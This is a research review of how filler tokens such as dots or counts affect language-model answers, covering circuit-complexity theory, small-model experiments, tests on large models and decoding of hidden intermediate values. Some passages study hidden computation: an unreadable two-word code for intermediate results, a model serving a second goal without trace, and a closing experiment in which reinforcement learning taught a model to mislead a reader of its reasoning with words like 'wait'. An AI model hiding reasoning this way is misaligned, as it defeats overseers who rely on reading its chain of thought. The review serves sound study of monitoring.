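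Training on more human-like written reasoning didn't help models use dots. These chains checked the first digits of a triple, and went on to the second digits only if the first ones added up to zero. In eight of nine runs, models trained on them did no better with dots than without. The ninth still got 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it probably made little use of them. In such a chain, later tokens depend on the results in earlier ones, and a model can't reproduce that dependence with dots.

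Most human reasoning is step-by-step in this way, so the researchers thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. Some later models do benefit, including DeepSeek V3, though nobody is known to have trained it on anything like written pair sums. The researchers also gave the small models an advantage that ordinary models lack, by building the position of each number into the input. The experiment therefore shows that models can do hidden parallel work at meaningless tokens, but not how often ordinary training produces this ability.

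### Which problems can filler help with?

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of the input numbers together meet a condition, which involves three nested choices. A question with k nested choices from n inputs has n^k combinations, so with n^k dots the model could give each combination its own dot. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* proposes that filler matters only for questions with more than two nested choices, since a layer of attention can already compare every pair of inputs.

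Theorists look for the outer limit by comparing models with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it at every input length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. The gates compute AND, OR and NOT, or are majority gates, which test whether most of their inputs are 1 and so allow counting. Without majority gates, these circuits can solve only the problems in a smaller class, AC0. Earlier work showed that a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, can solve only TC0 problems in a single forward pass. Adding filler tokens doesn't change this as long as their number grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

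*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that with enough filler, transformers can solve every problem in TC0. The proof extends the idea in the 3SUM table by giving every combination of choices its own filler token and using attention to count the combinations that meet the condition. It assumes an idealised form of attention that goes only to the highest-scoring positions, and a model that stores its numbers with more bits as the input gets longer. The paper also shows that repeating a block of layers adds the depth that filler lacks. A chain of thought is still more powerful than either method, if some widely believed conjectures about circuits are true.

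These results don't rule out that a model without filler is just as powerful. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that it is less powerful when models store each number in a fixed number of bits. A circuit can simulate a model without filler using a number of gates that grows as some fixed power of the input length, and some problems in AC0 need more gates than that. With filler, the model can simulate the larger circuits by using one token for each gate and one for each wire.

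This proof allows a different, freely chosen set of weights for each input length. When London and Kanade required a single simple procedure to generate all the weights, they could prove a gap only for models with a given number of layers and much more filler. They could not prove that filler adds anything for models whose precision grows with the input, because that would require solving a long-standing open problem about TC0 circuits.

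In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that much of the idealisation does not change which problems a model can solve. With enough filler, the class of solvable problems is the same for the usual soft attention as for the idealised kind, and widening the model does not enlarge it. Numerical precision and the number of layers do affect the class. Svete and colleagues conjecture that ordinary models without filler cannot solve every problem in these classes, but this remains unproved. The existing proofs also do not determine the least filler that a given problem needs.

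For a question of 1,000 tokens, n² is a million dots and n³ is a billion, but experiments on language models usually use a few hundred at most. The theorems show that filler can add parallel work, but they don't predict how much a hundred dots should help DeepSeek V3 with a sum.

London and Kanade's experiment again shows how hard such work is to learn. They trained two-layer models on parity, meaning whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. One parallel method checks whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on, then alternately adds and subtracts the results. For 1011 the checks give 1, 1, 1, 0, and 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the number of 1s is odd. When the models learned only from the final answer, they never beat chance at any length, with or without filler. When the training data also contained the result of each check, one per filler token, the models with filler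 learned parity for much longer strings than the models without, which fell to chance by 100 bits. The two groups are not quite comparable, because the models without filler were trained with a different hint, the parity of the string so far.

### The ceiling of a task

Filler can replace written reasoning only if the work is parallel enough. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a limit on accuracy. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit (a TC0 circuit of fixed depth) can reach on it, and calls a task serial if its ceiling is below 100%.

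Their necessity theorem covers any transformer, however it was trained. If you replace the chain of thought a model has written with something that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as dots, random tokens or the question repeated, the accuracy of the model's answers can't exceed the ceiling. This is because the answer then depends only on the question and the replacement. A shallow circuit can produce the replacement, and the forward pass that gives the answer is itself a shallow circuit. Run in sequence, they form another shallow circuit, and no shallow circuit can exceed the ceiling.

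This agrees with the 3SUM result. The ceiling for 3SUM is 100%, so the theorem allows a row of dots to replace the whole chain of thought.

He and colleagues wanted a task on which shallow circuits should score poorly, so they used a version of the shell game. The model gets a list of rearrangements of five objects, each made with an even number of swaps, and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as all of them in order. There are 60 such rearrangements, a set mathematicians call A5, so guessing is right one time in 60, or 1.7%. For long lists, no shallow circuit can do noticeably better than guessing, provided that fixed-depth circuits can't do everything that pairwise merging can. Most theorists believe they can't, but nobody has proved it.

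He and colleagues trained small models on A5 and on three other sets of moves. The table gives the approximate accuracies of four-layer models on lists of 128 moves.

| Moves to combine | Ceiling | With a written chain | Chain replaced by filler | Trained without a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns of a dial with 60 positions | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 100% |
| A4 × Z5, where order matters but a shallow circuit can cope | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 25% |
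| S5, all 120 rearrangements of five objects | 1.7% | 100% | 0.8% | 0.8% or 1.7%, depending on the run |
| A5, the 60 even rearrangements | 1.7% | 100% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Replacing the chain reduced accuracy to chance on all four tasks, including the dial, where the theorem allows 100%. A model trained to write every intermediate result had apparently learned no other way to answer. So a fall to chance after the chain is replaced does not show that the task is serial. The models trained without a chain are a better test. They solved the dial completely and failed on A5, as the theory predicts. But they got only 25% on A4 × Z5, because training did not find the perfect shallow solution that exists.

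Without a chain, deeper models could track more moves of A5, as the theory suggests. A two-layer model could track about the first 8, a four-layer model about 30 and an eight-layer model about 110, however long the list was.

In another test, the models wrote down only every second result, every fourth, and so on, and all of them performed at chance. He and colleagues conclude that the chain has to grow with the input. But a chain with every second result also grows with the input, and a four-layer model that can track 30 moves has enough depth to combine two moves in one step. The failure seems to come more from the training than from the architecture.

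Reinforcement learning did not change the pattern. He and colleagues used three methods, including GRPO, to train models on lists of 32 moves, rewarding only the final answer. After training, the models reached 71–80% accuracy with their chains of thought and 1.4–1.9% when filler or other uninformative text replaced those chains.

They also gave the A5 task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With its full chain of thought, the largest model got 62% right on lists of four moves and 29% on lists of eight. With filler or no chain of thought, no model got more than 3% right at any length. This is weak evidence for the ceiling, because the models did just as badly on the dial and on A4 × Z5. Four moves also need only two rounds of merging, so lack of depth can hardly explain the failures on those lists.

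### Erasing and shuffling chains on mathematics problems

He and colleagues then tested whether reasoning models' answers to ordinary mathematics problems depend on the content of their reasoning. They used three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs), with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3-32B. Each model wrote its reasoning as usual. The researchers then edited the reasoning and forced the model to answer immediately.

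The four models lost 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500 when filler of the same length replaced the chain of thought. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025. Random tokens, the question repeated and an empty chain gave results within 11 points of each other. On MATH-500 the models still got 13–33% right without their chains, and the largest model did best.

The theorem does not imply these losses, because a shallow circuit could in principle store all the answers to MATH-500. The benchmark therefore has no known ceiling below 100%. Some of the loss may also occur because the replacements were unfamiliar to the model. Four different replacements gave similar results, which makes it less likely that one of them was unusually confusing, but all four were unlike normal reasoning.

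When Qwen3-32B had to answer the 2024 AIME problems after only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of its reasoning, it got 13%, 33% and 60% right. The correct answer already appeared in that part of the chain for 16%, 38% and 68% of the problems. So the model could seldom do more than pick out an answer it had already written.

This also explains why shuffling sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on every model and benchmark. The sentence with the answer was still intact. Shuffling individual tokens was as harmful as erasing the chain. Accuracy fell to 0% on AIME and 33% on MATH-500, even though the answer still appeared somewhere in 33–45% of the shuffled chains. He et al. argue that the model would have to put the tokens back in order, which is serial work. But they also prove that two models can write identical chains and respond in opposite ways to shuffling, with one keeping perfect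 accuracy and the other falling almost to chance. Accuracy may therefore drop after shuffling only because the model can't read scrambled text.

He and colleagues found the same pattern in 19 checkpoints of Qwen3 models that they had trained further with GRPO, some with correct rewards and some with random ones. They excluded three other checkpoints whose forced answers did not depend on the chain at all.

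These experiments could miss the help an odd token gave, because once a chain states the answer, the model no longer needs the steps that led there. A stray word might have helped the model find the next step, but deleting it afterwards would not change the answer. A fairer test would remove the word as soon as it appears and let the model continue from there.

### Informative but unreadable

The necessity theorem requires a chain that carries information, but people don't have to be able to read it. Six words in a row, each either "illusions" or "marinade", can form 64 different strings, enough to name all 60 rearrangements in A5. A model could write every intermediate result in this code and solve lists of any length, while a reader would see only repetition. Nobody has shown that o3's repeated words work like this, but the theorem does not rule it out.

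The theorem also doesn't show that every word in a necessary chain of thought is useful, and many could be vestigial. He and colleagues prove separately that if a chain raises accuracy above the ceiling, no shallow circuit could have written it, so its tokens must build on one another over many steps. But this applies to the chain as a whole. Any tokens that a shallow circuit could fill in from the question and the rest of the chain contribute nothing to the result.

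When a model writes a run of dots itself, it can also encode a little information in the run's length. GPT-5's blocks of dots were nearly all the same length, so their length could carry almost no information. Their placement could still carry some, but otherwise such a block can only add width.

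## Do current models answer better when given filler tokens?

The first tests on large language models found almost no benefit from filler. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, replacing its chains of thought with strings of dots of various lengths, up to that of the longest chain. Accuracy didn't rise on any set and fell slightly on some. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 didn't benefit either. GPT-4 gained about ten percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, but showed no clear gain on three other mathematical tasks.

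### Newer models and a count to 300

Results changed with the models of 2025. Brauer and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that several Claude and Gemini models did better with filler, without being trained to use it. The models had to answer maths problems immediately, with no written reasoning, and the filler was a count placed after each problem. With a count to 300, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.2% to 51.1%.

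Repeating the problem several times worked about as well as counting. Unlike filler, the repeated text carries information about the question. It may instead help because the model can process every word of the second copy with the whole problem available.

The prompt also told the model that the count would give it extra room to work on the problem. Perhaps this sentence made the model treat the question as one that deserved a correct answer, and the count itself did nothing. Changing the wording tests this:

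| Prompt for Opus 4.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Count to 300, with the explanation | 51.1% |
| Count to 300, with no explanation | 50.4% |
| Count to 300, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| The explanation, but no count | 45.8% |

The improvement depends on the number of filler tokens and hardly at all on how the prompt describes them. Baherwani and colleagues got the same result on four-digit multiplication, using the repeated word "pause" as filler. Opus 4.5 scored 71.8% without filler, 80.7% when the prompt announced the filler, and 80.8% when it didn't.

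Greenblatt also tested multi-hop questions, in which the model needs one fact to look up the next. Brauer and colleagues report that 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. Three look-ups in a row can fit into one pass through a large model's layers, so filler could help even though it adds only parallel computation, not more sequential steps. The extra positions could make each look-up more reliable, or let the model finish it in fewer layers.

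### Four tasks in two open models

Outside researchers can't inspect the computation inside Claude or Gemini, so Brauer and colleagues studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose weights are public. Kimi K2 is a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used four kinds of question, each with at least one intermediate result that the model has to find before it can answer.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
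|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | If bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, what is 2cad − 29? | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

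The equations also included irrelevant variables, so the model couldn't just use the latest numbers. This task was too hard for Kimi K2, so the researchers gave it an easier version, and its scores on that version aren't comparable with DeepSeek V3's.

Each prompt began with five sample questions, each with the same filler and a correct answer but no reasoning. For one-fact addition, the researchers kept only facts that the model got right at least three times out of four when asked for the fact alone. So when the model answered wrongly, it usually knew the fact, such as Mozart's age at death, but failed to recall it and add to it within one forward pass.

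Longer filler helped more up to a point, after which the gains levelled off and then shrank. On one-fact addition, scrambled counts and alphabets also helped, but less than ordered ones of the same length, so the number of positions can't be all that matters. A sequence with no pattern may disrupt the model's processing and cancel part of the benefit.

Filler before the question didn't help, and Baherwani and colleagues found the same with Opus 4.5. Placing filler there raised its accuracy by 1.6 points on multiplication and lowered it by 1.6 points on arithmetic, both within the margin of error. This counts against the idea that filler works only as a signal to be careful, since a signal should work in either place, whereas the model can't start computing an answer until it has read the question.

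On two-fact addition, counting filler changed many more of DeepSeek V3's answers than the three-point gain suggests. Of 1,500 answers, it corrected 135 that had been wrong. For the net gain to be only three points, it must also have made 80 or 90 right answers wrong.

With filler tokens, Qwen 3 480B, a large open model from Alibaba, improved from 43% to 47% on letter positions but did no better on addition.

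### Filler that the model writes itself

DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had not gone through reinforcement learning for chains of thought. Brauer and colleagues also tested Kimi K2.5, a successor that had. They suppressed its reasoning by inserting an empty block where it would normally write its chain of thought. Filler raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% on two-fact addition and from 31% to 46% on the equations. These figures are for the best filler condition on each task, so they may be slightly too high.

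In another test, Kimi K2.5 had to write the filler itself. The researchers showed it sample questions with filler and told it not to reason in words. Of 1,300 attempts at the equations, 927 followed the format. In most of the others, the model skipped the dots and answered immediately, and in about 1% it reasoned in words. When it followed the format, its accuracy was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with a count to 25.

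Excluding failed attempts could distort this comparison if the model breaks the format more often on some questions than on others. This problem was severe when Baherwani and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to write counting filler before arithmetic answers. The model reasoned explicitly in about 60% of its outputs. Its accuracy was 67.4% on the remaining outputs, but about 58% when they prevented it from reasoning. It had apparently reasoned on the harder questions, so discarding those outputs left the easier ones. Kimi K2.5 rarely reasoned in words, and filler supplied by the researchers gave it a similar gain, so selection probably explains little of its improvement.

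### One addition, step by step

Brauer and colleagues used three methods to study what happens at the filler positions, which can't be inferred from better answers alone. To see how the methods fit together, suppose the prompt asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The question is followed by the label "Filler:", ten dots and the label "Answer:". The model has to find 74 and 6 and add them to get 80.

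The first method measures attention. At the position that produces the answer, 70–90% of the attention goes to the instructions and sample questions, with or without filler. About 20% is left for the question and what follows it. As the one-fact addition measurements showed, filler diverts most of that away from the question. In one middle layer, ten dots received 13% of all the attention from the answer, and a hundred dots received 18%. Between 5% and 12% of the dots' own attention went to the question in the middle layers, and about 20% of the later dots' attention went to earlier dots. The researchers call this a relay, in which information passes from the question to the dots and then to the answer.

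Attention shows where information could flow, but not what that information is. The second method, the logit lens, gives a rough reading of the content. A model normally converts only the numbers from its last layer into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's numbers, as if the model had stopped there. If "74" is then the most likely number at one of the dots, the model has probably retrieved tungsten's atomic number by that point.

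In the two-fact additions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the first atomic number (here 74) was clearest at the "Filler:" label, where it was the top number in 78.7% of cases in layer 50 of about 60. The second (here 6) was clearest at one of the dots, where it was the top number in 57.8% of cases. The sum was clearest at the answer position in layer 59, where it was the top number in 88.5% of cases. Without filler, the sum also appeared at the answer position, but the two atomic numbers were faint and not clearly separated. Filler seems to let the model retrieve the two numbers at different positions beforehand, so less has to be computed at the answer position.

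When DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong answer, both atomic numbers were still readable, but the correct sum was almost absent. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model had retrieved the facts and failed to add them. The readable atomic numbers support this, but the missing sum is weaker evidence because the last layers mostly reflect the answer the model is about to give, which here was wrong.

A number can be readable at a position without the model using it. The third method, the KV-cache transplant, is the copying test that showed dots in one-fact additions held something specific to the question. In every layer, each position stores a key, which determines how strongly later positions attend to it, and a value, the information they receive. The researchers copied keys and values from one question (the donor) into another (the target).

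Suppose the target question is tungsten plus carbon and the donor question is iridium plus carbon. Iridium has atomic number 77 and carbon 6, so the donor's answer is 83. If the model uses the number stored at the dots, copying the donor's keys and values into the target should make 83 more likely, even though tungsten is still in the question. Brauer and colleagues tried this with 50 dots on 405 pairs of questions that differed only in the first element. The donor's answer typically rose from 88th to 18th place among the target's possible next tokens.

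They then copied only the 12 filler positions where the logit lens had often shown the first number. This moved the donor's answer up 65 places, while copying the other 41 moved it up only 12. Pairs that differed in the second element gave a similar result, with 16 positions accounting for 49 of the 58 places gained. So the model gets the number largely from the positions where the logit lens shows it.

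But the transplant seldom made the model give the donor's answer. It did so in 7.4% of the pairs when the whole filler region came from the donor and the first element differed, and in 13% in one-fact addition with 100 dots. On the equations, the transplant changed 34.7% of the answers, but only 6.4% became the donor's answer. The dots therefore influence the answer without fully determining it. The model can still attend to the original question, and the conflict between that question and the transplanted dots may lead it to give neither the original answer nor the donor's.

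### Filler is not a hidden chain of thought

The equations give a way to check whether the model works through an invisible derivation across the dots, one step at a time. In the table's example, the model starts from bec = 50, doubles it to 100, subtracts 21 to get cad = 79, then doubles that to 158 and subtracts 29 to get 129.

When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its reasoning, the logit lens showed each of these values just before the model wrote it. When it had to answer immediately, the values appeared at the answer position, with the earlier ones in earlier layers. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order by layer but were spread over many positions, so the computation looked more like an ordinary forward pass with extra positions than like a written derivation. This fits the theoretical limit on filler, which adds no sequential steps. Brauer and colleagues treat the result as a visual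 comparison on one task, not as proof that the two methods of solving the equations differ.

### How much could the researchers decode?

The heatmaps behind these findings required the researchers to know the right intermediate results in advance. Someone monitoring a model wouldn't know them, so Brauer and colleagues built a procedure that works without them. It applies the logit lens to the second half of the layers at every filler position. It then subtracts the average reading over many questions, which removes tokens that appear regardless of the question, and sums what remains to list the 50 strongest tokens. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives this list without the question and guesses what the first model was working on.

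The table shows how often this recovered the hidden values for questions that the model had answered correctly. Where there are two values, both had to be recovered.

| Hidden value | Model | Among the top two tokens | Among Sonnet's top two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact in a one-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Both facts in a two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
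| Both facts in a two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| The name of the city or element | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| The name of the city or element | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| The middle variable in the equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

When the researchers gave Sonnet the token list from a different question, its accuracy fell to about 1%, so it wasn't just guessing the values from the type of task. For two-fact addition, it relied heavily on element names that appeared in the list alongside the numbers. Given only the numbers, it did about as well as simply taking the top two. When the researchers kept the names but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, Sonnet still found both correct numbers in 39.2% of cases for DeepSeek V3, presumably because it knew the elements' atomic numbers. Even so, the names came from the hidden state of the model being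 studied.

These conditions were favourable for decoding because every hidden value was a number or a name, and Sonnet's instructions specified how many numbers or what general kind of thing to look for. A plan or a comparison between two options might not correspond to any single token, and the logit lens can't show information stored in a form unrelated to the model's vocabulary. The results show that dots can hold readable intermediate results on simple tasks, but not that all computation at filler positions is readable.

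### Tests in which dots did nothing

Other recent work found no benefit from dots. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested whether models that answer without reasoning do better when the prompt appears twice. Repetition improved performance in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and worsened it in none. On NameIndex, a task made for the study, it raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21.3% to 97.3%. Padding the prompt with dots to the same length didn't improve performance, so these gains must come from seeing the information again.

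Repeating the whole prompt doesn't always help either. *PARTREP* (2026) found that it raised the average accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, by about 1.6 points, but lowered accuracy on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two broad tests of knowledge. The paper suggests that the longer prompt may make relevant details harder to find, and that repeating only selected parts avoids this.

The null result for dots is consistent with the gains in Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 if filler helps only some models or only on some tasks. The differences between the experiments give several reasons to expect this.

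The tasks differ in how much they could gain from extra computation. In the tests by Lanham and colleagues, a written chain of thought raised accuracy by 15 points on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but by less than five points on six other benchmarks, and it lowered accuracy on the eighth. If a written chain of thought adds only two points on a science quiz, dots are unlikely to add more. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks with clear intermediate steps, on which their models often failed when they had to answer immediately.

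For filler to help, a task also needs to be neither too easy nor too hard. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler had no effect on arithmetic problems that Qwen3.5-397B almost never solved, and a model that already gets everything right cannot improve. Between these extremes, whether filler helps may depend on how close the model is to the right answer without it.

The gains also differ between models. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models and found, for instance, gains of 10 to 11 points in Opus 4.5 but no significant gain in GLM-5. Among open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, found that the smaller ones benefited more. On multiple-choice questions, the smallest model gained up to 12.4 points, while the larger ones gained much less. That maximum is the best result from many combinations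 of six kinds of filler with lengths from 16 to 8,192 tokens, so it probably overstates the typical benefit. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the largest recent models can use filler.

The studies also differ in whether the prompt included sample questions. Brauer and colleagues always provided five that contained filler, which showed the model that a short answer would follow the dots. Lanham and colleagues provided none, and suggested that accuracy fell slightly on some benchmarks because rows of dots were unlike the model's training text. Jang and colleagues also provided none, and saw accuracy fall to between 20% and 30% in almost every case once the filler exceeded 1,024 tokens, about what guessing among four options would give. In their tests, filler just before the word "Answer:" often helped, while filler after it did harm, because the most likely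 token after a long row of dots is another dot. Sample questions can't be essential, though, since some models gained without them.

Some of the disagreement may be statistical. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 2.2 points, so a true gain of three points would often go undetected. Comparing answers to the same questions makes the test more sensitive, which is how Brauer and colleagues could distinguish the small gain on two-fact addition from chance. But the rises from 31% to 61% on 800 questions and from 31% to 46% on 1,000 are far too large to be due to chance.

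### Gains from tokens before the question

*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports results that don't fit the idea that filler gives the model somewhere to work on the question. They put long rows of slashes or similar symbols before the question, where the model can't yet work on it, and all six models they tested improved on mathematics, usually by a little. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 72.3% to 74.6% and Llama-3.1-8B from 41.8% to 42.1%. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen-2.5-32B rose from 17.6% to 22.8%. But that test has only 30 problems, so the gain is about one and a half problems, averaged over five runs.

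They propose that the symbols change how the model processes the question itself. The model divides a fixed total of attention among all earlier positions. Each symbol gets a small share, and because the symbols are identical, their contributions all push the numbers at the question's positions in roughly the same direction. In the first layer, this leaves fewer of the model's internal signals close to zero and more of them large. The researchers suggest that digits and operators benefit most because an unusually large part of their signal is otherwise near zero.

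To test this, they adjusted the near-zero signals directly, with no extra tokens in the prompt, and got similar improvements. This supports their claim that a shift in signals can be enough, but it doesn't show that every gain from filler works this way. Such a shift can't easily explain why Brauer and colleagues found a benefit only when filler came after the question, or why transplanting particular dots moved the answer towards a particular number. Filler probably helps in at least two ways, with computation at the extra positions producing much of the gain on tasks like two-fact addition, and changes in attention producing some smaller gains elsewhere. Measuring accuracy alone can't show which of these caused an improvement.

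### Capacity without selection

In nearly all these experiments, a researcher put the filler into the prompt. Even when Kimi K2.5 wrote its own dots, it was following instructions and copying the format of the samples. The results show that a model can benefit from meaningless tokens, but not that training made it more likely to write them.

The comparison between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 also gives no sign that reinforcement learning for reasoning strengthened the ability. Filler raised scores on two-fact addition by about eight points in Kimi K2, before this training, and nine in Kimi K2.5, after it. On the equations, the gains were 18 and 15 points. The logit lens showed the same arrangement of intermediate results in both models. But the models may differ in other ways, and the tests prevented Kimi K2.5 from reasoning as it had been trained to.

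Models may instead learn to use filler through ordinary training on text. Jang and colleagues examined intermediate checkpoints and found that models gradually got better at using filler during pretraining, when they learn to predict text, and instruction tuning, when they learn to follow requests. This makes sense because an error at a later token also changes what the model learns to compute at earlier ones. A comma or line break carries little information by itself, but the model can learn to use its position to prepare for what comes next, and might then do the same with a filler dot.

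If a model can answer better when given filler tokens such as dots, reinforcement learning could select for writing them, but only if the model sometimes writes them unprompted. The dots would also have to help more than the words the model could write instead, since words provide just as many token positions and can also carry results from one step to the next.

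## When models are trained with meaningless tokens, do they learn to use them?

Researchers can test whether reward selects filler by letting a model write filler during training and tracking how its use changes. When Baherwani and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-235B, the model soon settled on a few kinds of filler, but after training it answered no better with filler than without. In an IBM study, models learned to use a vocabulary of invented symbols effectively, but only after training had linked the symbols to reasoning in words.

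### The best filler differs from model to model

Before training any models, Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 of them on four-digit multiplication and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. Each model saw ten solved examples and then had to answer immediately. Filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. The table shows how six of the models did without filler and with a count from 1 to 100 as filler.

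| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but the researchers had to discard the roughly 90% of its outputs that contained explicit reasoning, and discarding them probably inflated the score.

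Counting was the most helpful of the 17 kinds of filler for Opus 4.5 but didn't help Qwen3-235B, which gained from other kinds. When Qwen3-235B had to count the variables in a piece of code, all 17 kinds helped, and animal names helped much more than Fibonacci numbers. Its successor, Qwen3.5-397B, got 90.6% of the multiplications right without filler but almost none with animal names, because it abandoned the short answer format and wrote very long outputs. Some of the differences between fillers therefore come from the kind of text the filler leads the model to write, rather than from computation.

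Qwen3-235B seems to benefit from filler in more than one way. On the variable-counting task, a simple classifier was trained to predict the answer from the model's internal activations at the filler positions. At layer 75 it was right 70.0% of the time with animals and 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing. So information about the answer builds up at the filler positions, and more of it builds up with the better filler. On multiplication without examples, by contrast, using a count as filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%, and almost as much, to 60.7%, when the count tokens had no access to the question.

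Filler also helped models follow an extra instruction to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. Opus 4.5 did this for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its accuracy on the other questions did not change. Qwen3-235B went from never writing "N/A" to writing it for 98.8% of the odd products, but its accuracy on the rest fell from 69.4% to 52.1%. Baherwani and colleagues take this as evidence that a model could serve a second goal without leaving a trace in its output. But this condition was easy to check without multiplying, because a product is odd only if both numbers end in an odd digit. On two harder conditions, filler gave Opus 4.5 no significant gain.

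### Reward changed the choice of filler, but the benefit did not last

The researchers then trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning. The prompt listed the kinds of filler and told the model that it could encode its reasoning in which filler it chose and how it ordered it. At each training step, the model attempted each of 32 problems 32 times, writing filler and then an answer each time. The reward was 1 for an exact answer and 0 otherwise.

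The model tried many kinds of filler at first, including some it made up, such as lists of cities and shapes. On multiplication, it settled on colours, fruits and the NATO spelling alphabet (alpha, bravo, charlie) after about 30 steps. On nested arithmetic, it was still changing its filler late in training.

The model's preferred fillers barely improved its answers. Compared with no filler, they raised the share of multiplication problems that the model solved at least once in eight tries by 1.07 percentage points, with little gain on a single try. The researchers speculate that the model uses the filler to explore several candidate answers within a forward pass. They also suggest, more simply, that different fillers lead to more varied answers, so eight tries cover more possibilities. That variety could help during training, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that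 are all right or all wrong, but it would not help a user who asks only once.

After 114 steps of training on multiplication, the model's accuracy with neither examples nor filler had risen from 42.0% to 66.5%. The NATO alphabet had raised accuracy by 2.9 points before training but now lowered it by 1.7, while counting raised it by 2.0. The paper does not make clear whether this is the run in which the model settled on NATO words. If it is, the model settled on a filler that made its answers slightly less accurate, although differences this small could be partly chance.

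The most precise test used 10,000 problems and random numbers as filler. The trained model scored 73.19% without filler, 73.62% when the researchers supplied the numbers and 73.30% when it wrote them itself. Neither gain is distinguishable from zero, and a true gain of more than about 1.7 points is unlikely. In five comparisons before training, random numbers had added between 0.8 and 3.6 points, so if anything, training reduced the benefit.

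In this experiment, accuracy rose while a few kinds of filler crowded out the rest. Reward could hardly have selected those kinds for their usefulness, although such selection would produce the same pattern. Under the covariance rule, a filler that improves the answer gets a positive push when the model chooses it. The optimiser removed that push by applying the advantage only to the answer and giving every filler token an advantage of zero. The researchers argue that training can still discover useful filler, since the choice of filler affects the probability of the right answer. However, that effect teaches the model to answer better after a given filler and does not reward it for choosing that filler. The preferences more likely came from shared weights, with updates to the answers also changing the probabilities of the filler.

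The favourite fillers may never have helped. Or they may have helped early on and persisted after the model learned to multiply without them, which would fit the large rise in its unaided accuracy. Ordinary outcome-only training, which credits every token, might still select filler that helps, but we can't tell from this run because it gave filler no credit.

Training a model to imitate another model's filler didn't work either. The researchers had Opus 4.5 write filler before answers to arithmetic problems and trained Qwen3-235B to copy it. They varied the filler (counting or dots), the problems (all of them or only those Opus had solved), and the training target (the whole output or only the answer). Qwen3-235B got better at arithmetic every time, but by the same amount with or without filler. The count doesn't contain whatever Opus computes while writing it, so another model can't learn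 that computation by copying the count. The test was also hard, because no filler had helped Qwen3-235B with arithmetic before this training.

### Rewards that ask for something else

Baherwani and colleagues also tried rewards meant to make a model hide computation in ordinary-looking text. In one run, the model earned reward for answering correctly and lost reward if the original model, before this training, could reach the right answer by reading the same reasoning. The trained model learned to state the right answer early, write "wait" or "however", and then argue its way to a wrong conclusion. The original model accepted that conclusion, while the trained model gave the answer stated before "wait" or "however". So training can quite quickly give a common word a function that only the trained model recognizes, when the reward encourages it.

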